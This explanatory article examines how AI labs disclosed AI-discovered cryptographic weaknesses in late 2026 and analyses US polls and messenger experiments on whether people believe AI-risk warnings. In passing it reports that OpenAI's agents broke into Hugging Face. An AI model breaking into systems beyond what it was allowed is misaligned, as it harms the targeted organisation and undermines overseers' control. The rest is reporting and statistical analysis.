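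The reassurance about RSA-2048 would also settle little for Bitcoin's owners, since Bitcoin's signatures use elliptic curves, not RSA. TechCentral.ie overstated the threat when it wrote that Bitcoin uses "the very encryption that AI lockpicks can tumble", because nobody had publicly named elliptic curves as one of the affected systems.

### When word leaked before the fix

The details of the PHP2Shell flaws of October 2026, by comparison, came out too early. An estimated 70 percent of websites use PHP, a programming language. The Next Web reported that researchers using OpenAI and Google models had found two critical flaws in it, and PHP's developers released emergency fixes on October 21. In *AI #191*, thezvi wrote that a leak had made the problem public a day before the fix was available, and called it probably the worst day in the history of cybersecurity.

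The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*. By October 26 attackers had successfully attacked a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass exploitation. A week after the first post, thezvi wrote in *AI #192* that the wider wave of hacks had not yet done major damage, mostly because friendly researchers had carried out the important ones.

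This doesn't show that the leak was harmless. The sites that limited access may have prevented attacks, and five days is a short time. But website owners could limit access as soon as they heard about the leak, and they had a fix to install soon afterwards.

Cryptography is much slower to replace. The NSA warned that some devices have algorithms built into their hardware, so owners may have to buy new devices. Researchers who find an ordinary software flaw usually tell its maker and wait, often for 90 days. Aaronson, quoted by seemorerocks, pointed out that if someone broke RSA or Bitcoin, "the parties to notify are the entire world". Keeping the break secret until everyone has switched may take years, which gives the secret many more chances to leak.

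### Being believed without helping attackers

If a developer publishes an attack in full, other people can check it, but criminals can also use it. Anthropic could take that risk in July, when it published attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature method, and on a weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key. A modest speed-up like the AES result is harder to verify, because even if a computer checks a formal proof of it, a human expert must still check that the proof proves the right claim.

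In the spring of 2026, Google researchers designed a way for a future quantum computer to break 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography with fewer computing resources than earlier methods. Aaronson reports in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* that they published a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a reader that the design exists without revealing it.

OpenAI and Anthropic offered no zero-knowledge proof in December. They did not explain why, but such a proof has to state what it proves. Google's proof revealed that elliptic curves were somewhat more vulnerable to a quantum computer that nobody had built. If the December findings work on ordinary computers, as Carter guessed, a similar proof would show hostile governments which algorithm to study and that the effort would pay off. Publishing a hash of the withheld papers, as Anthropic did for the flaws that Claude Mythos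 Preview found, would have been safer. The hash would let the companies prove later what they knew in December, but it would not help anyone judge the danger now.

The remaining option is to show the evidence privately to someone the public has reason to trust. This also had a precedent in April, when researchers at the quantum computing company Oratomic briefed US officials before publishing a codebreaking paper, according to TIME (2026). The approach worked fairly well in December. Before the NSA's statement, the public had one respected academic's account of what unnamed people had told him. Afterwards, the public knew that the discovery was real and affected systems in use, and Whitehouse added that it was valid.

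The developers could have made the same claims, but people would have had more reason to doubt them. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, and critics had been calling its warnings marketing for a year. The NSA and Britain's agency have codebreakers who can judge a mathematical attack, and neither agency sells an AI model. Both also spy, which is easier when other people use weak encryption, so calling for stronger encryption goes partly against their interests. But they must also protect their own governments' secrets, and they had been recommending the switch for years. Whitehouse has not said whether British experts reproduced the result or relied on what the Americans showed them.

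The companies' own deadline is a different kind of evidence, because moving all their systems by mid-2027 will take money and staff. Outsiders can check part of the move, since a browser can show what encryption a website uses. But the deadline doesn't show that a hospital or a small bank needs to move as fast, because AI companies hold models that foreign spies would very much like to steal.

OpenAI and Anthropic now hold the codebreaking methods too. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raised the possibility that hackers could steal the methods from the labs. To Thema Online's *Συναγερμός για την ασφάλεια του Διαδικτύου* mentioned a Financial Times report on gaps in how the two companies protect their advanced models from state spies. The companies wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security, but they did not describe the measures.

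By December 5 the public still did not know which algorithms were affected, how much computing power an attack would need, whether the two companies had found the same weakness, or whether the rumours had changed the timetable. A security executive told Infosecurity Magazine that he thought the RSA-2048 rumour had "spawned" the NSA's advisory. The rumour is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the companies' statement shows that the government was responding to real findings. Officials may still have spoken sooner than they had planned because the story was already public, but only they and the companies know the planned date.

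## Whom people believe about AI risk: polls and messenger experiments

Pollsters repeatedly questioned Americans about AI in the weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and some of the results seem to conflict. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) described a poll for Politico in which 63 percent of adults saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. About half thought that the AI leaders who warn of this believe what they say, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet 73 percent were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, as some of those leaders had warned.

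### Distrusting the speaker and accepting the warning

At least 47 percent of adults in Quinnipiac's poll must both distrust AI leaders and worry about AI, because the two groups add up to 147 percent. In Politico's poll, roughly 13 percent or more saw a moderate or greater risk but did not say that the leaders were sincere (63 minus about 50).

Part of the explanation is that "trust" covers several judgements. Quinnipiac asked how much people trusted the leaders of AI companies, and Politico asked whether those leaders believed their own warnings. Someone can think that executives are honest about a danger and still not trust them to handle it. If a bus driver known for recklessness shouts that the brakes have failed, the passengers will probably believe it, and the driver's reputation makes neglected brakes more plausible. Similarly, people who think AI companies are careless have an extra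 reason to fear what those companies build.

Listeners may also consider executives well informed even while doubting their motives. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) acknowledges that when a company warns of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, critics hear hypocrisy or "fear-based marketing". But the big developers work with new models weeks before the public sees them, so they are often warning about progress that no one else can see. This also makes their warnings harder to check.

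The half of Americans who called the leaders sincere did not necessarily agree with them, because an executive can honestly believe that AI may kill everyone and be mistaken. An executive can also be sincere and have a commercial motive. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that in May 2026, large majorities thought AI companies were encouraging people to use AI in order to gain power and replace workers. Smaller majorities also thought the companies wanted to advance science and make everyday tasks easier. People who see several motives may well think that an executive believes a warning and also profits from it. Politico's published figures don't show how many people hold that view.

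In theory, even moderate suspicion should take away most of a warning's force. As before, let a sincere company warn in 40 of 100 cases with a real hazard and in 2 of 100 without one, which raises the odds by a factor of 20. A cynical company would issue the warning every time, for the publicity, so its warning carries no information. Now take a listener who thinks the company is equally likely to be either kind:

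- If the hazard is real, the listener should expect a warning in 70 of 100 cases (the average of 40 and 100).
- If it is not real, the listener should expect one in 51 of 100 cases (the average of 2 and 100).

The warning then raises the odds by a factor of only about 1.4. Someone who had put the chance of a real hazard at 20 percent would raise it to 26 percent, or to 83 percent if they were sure the company was sincere. These numbers are invented, but the example suggests that distrustful people who are worried mostly have reasons other than the warning.

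People had many reasons to worry about AI in September 2026 besides executives' warnings. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and some of the people giving warnings were current or former employees, not executives. Some fears are also much older. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and then brought up *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody". *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes nothing from him about any company's warning. He is one person, but his answer shows how someone can worry about AI without being influenced by Dario Amodei or Sam Altman.

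People can also support a politician without accepting his reassurance. President Trump called the fear of extinction a "hoax" on September 14, in the middle of Politico's three days of polling. In that poll, 60 percent of his 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 70 percent of Kamala Harris' voters. Some Trump voters had answered before he spoke, and others probably never heard the remark, but he had long been playing down such fears.

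### What the pollsters asked

Three more organisations published polls in the same weeks: CBS News with the polling firm YouGov, Reuters with Ipsos, and the Associated Press with NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers the first of the two Reuters polls, and Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* covers the second. The table compares what the pollsters asked. Quinnipiac's sample size comes from the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*.

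| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | September 13–15 | 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 63% at least moderate |
| CBS/YouGov | September 16–18 | 2,051 adults | Will AI models act on their own to harm people? | Most worry that they will |
| Reuters/Ipsos | September 17–20 | 1,277 adults | Have AI companies gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society? | 73% worry that they have not |
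| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac | Published September 30 | 1,202 adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Reuters/Ipsos | September 30–October 5 | Registered voters | Could AI get out of control and risk the future of humankind? | 62% yes |

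These questions differ in how much a person has to believe to say yes. Quinnipiac counted respondents as concerned if they were "somewhat" concerned about something that AI "could potentially" do, and only 38 percent were very concerned. In Politico's poll, the 63 percent included 26 percent who called the risk "moderate" and 37 percent who called it significant or destruction almost certain. Three months earlier, a poll of 3,008 registered voters had asked whether extinction was *likely*, and 27 percent said it was (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A journalist can therefore report that anywhere from 27 to 73 percent of Americans fear extinction, depending on which question the poll asked.

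One news article also overstated the results of Politico's poll a little. The poll asked how big people thought the risk was, but Landymore (2026) reported it under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. Someone can call a risk moderate without being terrified of it. The article also claims that the public is mostly "buying what AI leaders are saying", partly because only 26 percent called the warnings marketing. But about a quarter of respondents called the warnings neither sincere nor marketing, and calling someone sincere does not mean agreeing with them. The article does give the percentages, including the 22 percent who saw very little risk or none, so an attentive reader could correct the headline.

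The Associated Press ended its story with a paragraph giving the poll's sample size, dates and margin of error. The Los Angeles Times ran the same story as *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) but left out that paragraph, so its readers cannot tell how precise the 64 percent figure is.

People's answers about what to do about AI also depend heavily on the options a poll offers. When Politico offered two main options, 48 percent said AI was "good enough" and developers should pause, while 31 percent wanted development to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four, only 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. It looks as if many people choose a pause when there is no milder option, and a slowdown when there is. CBS News summed up its own poll by saying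 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 percent thought a slowdown would be good and 13 percent thought it would be bad. Senators on either side of the debate over a pause can therefore cite a poll result in their favor.

Americans' fears differ somewhat from those of Coxon, who was most afraid of AI that improves itself. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent chose AI agents harming humanity on their own.

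### Did the September warnings change opinion?

All these polls came after Coxon's thread, so none can show on its own whether the warnings made people more worried. That requires comparing them with earlier polls that asked the same question, and there are only a few.

| Question | Earlier result | After the thread |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI having a negative effect on society? (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September |
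| Will AI do more harm than good in your daily life? (Quinnipiac) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September |
| Could AI get out of control and risk the future of humankind? (Reuters/Ipsos, voters) | Roughly the same, August 2025 | 62%, October |

The Reuters/Ipsos rise from 36 to 39 percent was the highest figure since the pollsters began asking in March. It could easily be noise, though. Every poll questions a sample of people, and another sample would have given a slightly different answer. The usual size of this error is

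standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Here *p* is the share who gave an answer and *n* is the number of people in the sample. For 39 percent of 1,277 people, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points. If the August sample was about the same size, its standard error was about 1.3 points. The error in the *difference* between two polls is larger than the error in either, because both can be off:

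√(1.4² + 1.3²) ≈ 1.9 points

The 95 percent margin is about twice that, or nearly 4 points, so the real change was probably between a fall of 1 point and a rise of 7. If opinion had not changed, two polls of this size would still differ by 3 points or more about 12 percent of the time. The fact that the figure is the highest since March adds little evidence of a rise. If Ipsos asked every month, the newest of seven results would be the highest one time in seven by chance alone.

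The poll is also compatible with a real rise of 5 points, which would be politically important. About 69 percent of respondents said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. If that news caused the whole 3-point rise, it changed the answers of about 4 in 100 of the people who followed it (3 ÷ 0.69).

Half the people in that poll were unsure whether AI was having a positive or negative effect, or did not answer. Only 11 percent said the effect was positive. Yet 73 percent of the same sample worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Many Americans apparently have no settled view of what AI is doing to society now but still want more caution.

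Quinnipiac's figure fell by 2 points, which is even weaker evidence of a change. The pollsters gave a margin of error of 3.3 points for their March sample of 1,397, and with a slightly smaller sample in September, the margin for the difference between the two polls is about 5 points. The university described the result as "little changed".

Opinion had changed much more before the summer. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026. The share who expected more good than harm fell by 4 points and the share with no opinion fell by 7, so much of the increase probably came from people making up their minds. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 to 70 percent. Gallup (2026) found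 that Americans, especially young adults, had become less positive about AI after two years of improving attitudes. Newsmax's *Poll* (2026) reported that 57 percent of registered voters in an NBC News poll that ended on March 3 thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. These polls all came before the break-in at Hugging Face became public.

The October Reuters/Ipsos poll provides the best test for the fear of catastrophe, because its question is about the future of humankind and has a baseline from before the break-ins, the resignation and Amodei's essay. The share of voters who said yes had hardly changed in fourteen months. Government Technology gives a figure of 58 percent from what appears to be the same August 2025 poll, since its figure of 67 percent for consequences that nobody can control matches Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). The 4-point difference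 between that 58 percent and October's 62 percent is not good evidence of a rise, because the 58 percent seems to cover all respondents, whereas the 62 percent covers only registered voters.

In May 2023, 61 percent of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). Most Americans therefore already took the danger seriously two weeks before the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction. The two polls were worded differently, so they can't show that opinion stayed the same for three years.

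The AP-NORC poll and Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) are too different for their similar results to count as another sign of stability. Pew found in February that 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly, and AP-NORC found in September that 64 percent thought it was developing too fast. But 16 percent of Pew's respondents chose "not sure", while the three answers in the AP-NORC poll add up to 99 percent, so hardly anyone there failed to choose. If Pew's unsure respondents had split like everyone else, 75 percent would have said "too quickly" (63 ÷ 84), and the share would have fallen by September. If they had all chosen "about right", it would have risen by one point.

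Several of the most quoted questions have no earlier results to compare with. Quinnipiac's March release doesn't include the questions about human survival or trust in company leaders, and reports of the Politico poll give no earlier figures for the risk of destruction or the leaders' sincerity. Nobody can say, then, whether the wave of warnings in September changed how much Americans trust AI executives, whom 74 percent distrusted.

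### More important, if not more believable

People can believe in a risk without making it a political priority. In the poll that Jain describes, 27 percent of voters thought AI would probably cause human extinction, but only 6 percent of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters expected extinction but did not rank AI among their top concerns.

That was around the start of June, before the September jump in AI's importance to voters that David Shor measured. Together, the flat Reuters/Ipsos figure and the later jump suggest that the warnings reminded people of an existing fear more than they convinced anyone new. This would fit the social amplification framework fairly well, because attention can rise without any change in what people believe. But it is a guess, since Shor and Ipsos questioned different people and Shor's measure covered AI in general,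 including jobs and data centres.

The parties may also have moved apart. In a late May poll by YouGov (2026), 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll four months later, about three quarters of Democrats but about half of Republicans said "too fast". Trump had spent part of September arguing against a slowdown, so some Republicans may have followed him. Kasperson and colleagues predicted in 1988 that political groups would take up a risk and harden their positions. But again the pollsters and answer options differ, and that alone can shift a result by several points. On a similar question earlier in May, YouGov's figure for all Americans was 71 percent, the same as its figure for Democrats alone a few weeks later.

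Pollsters could settle some of this by repeating earlier questions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adults a set of core questions about AI in February and March 2026, and asked 1,320 adults the same questions in June and July. A third round this winter would show how opinion changed over the autumn, but it could not separate the effect of Coxon's thread from that of Amodei's essay, the break-ins or the election campaign, because they all reached the public within a few months.

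### Would people believe anyone else?

Polls give little evidence that Americans who distrust AI executives would rather hear from the government. In a CBS News poll in May, two thirds of Americans said government policy would probably or certainly not ensure that people use AI appropriately. In the AP-NORC poll, about 4 in 10 trusted neither party on AI, fewer than 2 in 10 trusted both equally, and 67 percent disapproved of how Trump was handling it. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57 percent of voters, including a third of Republicans, said the Trump administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough, or at all, and 54 percent of voters said the same of Congress.

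The same people want the government to act. About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent supported making companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Similarly, people distrust the executives but don't dismiss the danger, and many use AI despite doubts about it. In March, 51 percent of Americans had used it to research a topic, but only 21 percent thought they could trust its information most of the time.

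But parties and presidents don't usually give technical warnings. None of these pollsters asked about agencies that do, such as the National Security Agency, which warned about cryptography in December, or Britain's AI Security Institute. Someone who distrusts both parties might still believe a warning from one of these agencies.

Scientists probably start with an advantage. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey for the Future of Life Institute, found that Americans ranked scientific bodies and regulators above companies as decision-makers on AI development. The institute campaigns for strict limits on AI, and the question was about who should make decisions, not whom people believe. A survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that Americans wanted policy debates about AI to focus 57 percent on science and 42 percent on the public's values.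 That slight preference for science leaves a lot of room for disagreement about which scientists to listen to, and many leading AI scientists work for the companies that the public distrusts.

### Experiments that change the messenger

Polls record what people say about speakers, which may be a poor guide to how they react to a warning from one. A person who claims to distrust executives might still worry more after hearing an executive's warning. To test this, researchers have to give everyone the same message and randomly vary only the name attached to it. Any difference in belief between the groups afterwards must come from the name or from chance.

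A 2025 experiment of this kind tested how 2,142 Americans responded to messages about AI's environmental effects. It made little difference whether the messenger was a scientist or a journalist. With that many participants, a large difference would probably have shown up. But neither messenger has an obvious reason to exaggerate how much electricity AI uses, so the result is weak evidence of how people would respond to a company that might profit from its own warning. The messenger could also matter more when the warning is about extinction or secret codebreaking methods. People can check a claim about electricity against other sources, or even their own bills, but they have little except the speaker to go on when a claim is about an unreleased model.

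An experiment in China in April 2026 tested messengers closer to those in the American disputes, comparing how 635 adults responded to six sources, including AI companies and governments. If each participant saw only one source, there were about 106 people per source. With groups of that size, researchers can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more between two sources, which is large for a change of name on a short message. Detecting a difference half as big takes four times as many people, or more than 2,500 for six sources. Researchers also cannot infer from these results how Americans would respond, because people in the two countries may have very different opinions of their governments and companies.

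Better-known experiments on AI news varied the message instead of the messenger. Hoes and Gilardi, for example, showed that extinction headlines can raise concern, but they did not test whether the same warnings would have worked better from a scientist or worse from Sam Altman.

The Engagious focus groups came closer to testing executives as messengers. The executives' warnings left conservatives unconvinced, and Engagious concluded that its first script had failed to make a plausible case for worrying about catastrophe. This fits Quinnipiac's finding about trust. But Engagious then replaced the executives with a real break-in rather than another speaker, so the result may mean that conservatives distrust executives, or only that an event is more convincing than anyone's opinion.

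A better test for the American debate would give separate groups the same short warning, attributed to a chief executive, a researcher who has just resigned, a government laboratory, a university scientist or no one. Participants would rate the risk and then, separately, the speaker's honesty and knowledge. The researchers could also have the same speakers say that AI is safe. If a company's warning raises concern but its reassurance doesn't lower it, people are probably taking the company's interests into account, as they should if they think companies lose by warning. If neither message changes people's concern, they are more likely to be ignoring the company. Asking again a month later would also help, since people may remember a warning after forgetting who gave it.

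Neither the polls nor these experiments sampled legislators, which leaves a serious gap in the evidence on how warnings turn into laws. Legislators receive warnings under different conditions from the public. They can question a witness, ask an agency for a classified briefing or have their staff read a technical report. Some know the speakers personally. Ted Cruz, for example, has recalled what Elon Musk told him about the odds of catastrophe. Legislators also have to think about their party and donors.

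Legislators read polls, so public opinion can reach them even if no particular messenger does. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 80 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans supported stricter regulation of AI. That support could lead a member of Congress to vote for a safety bill even if they think the extinction warnings are nonsense. Members who fully believe the warnings might still wait until more voters rank AI among their most important issues.
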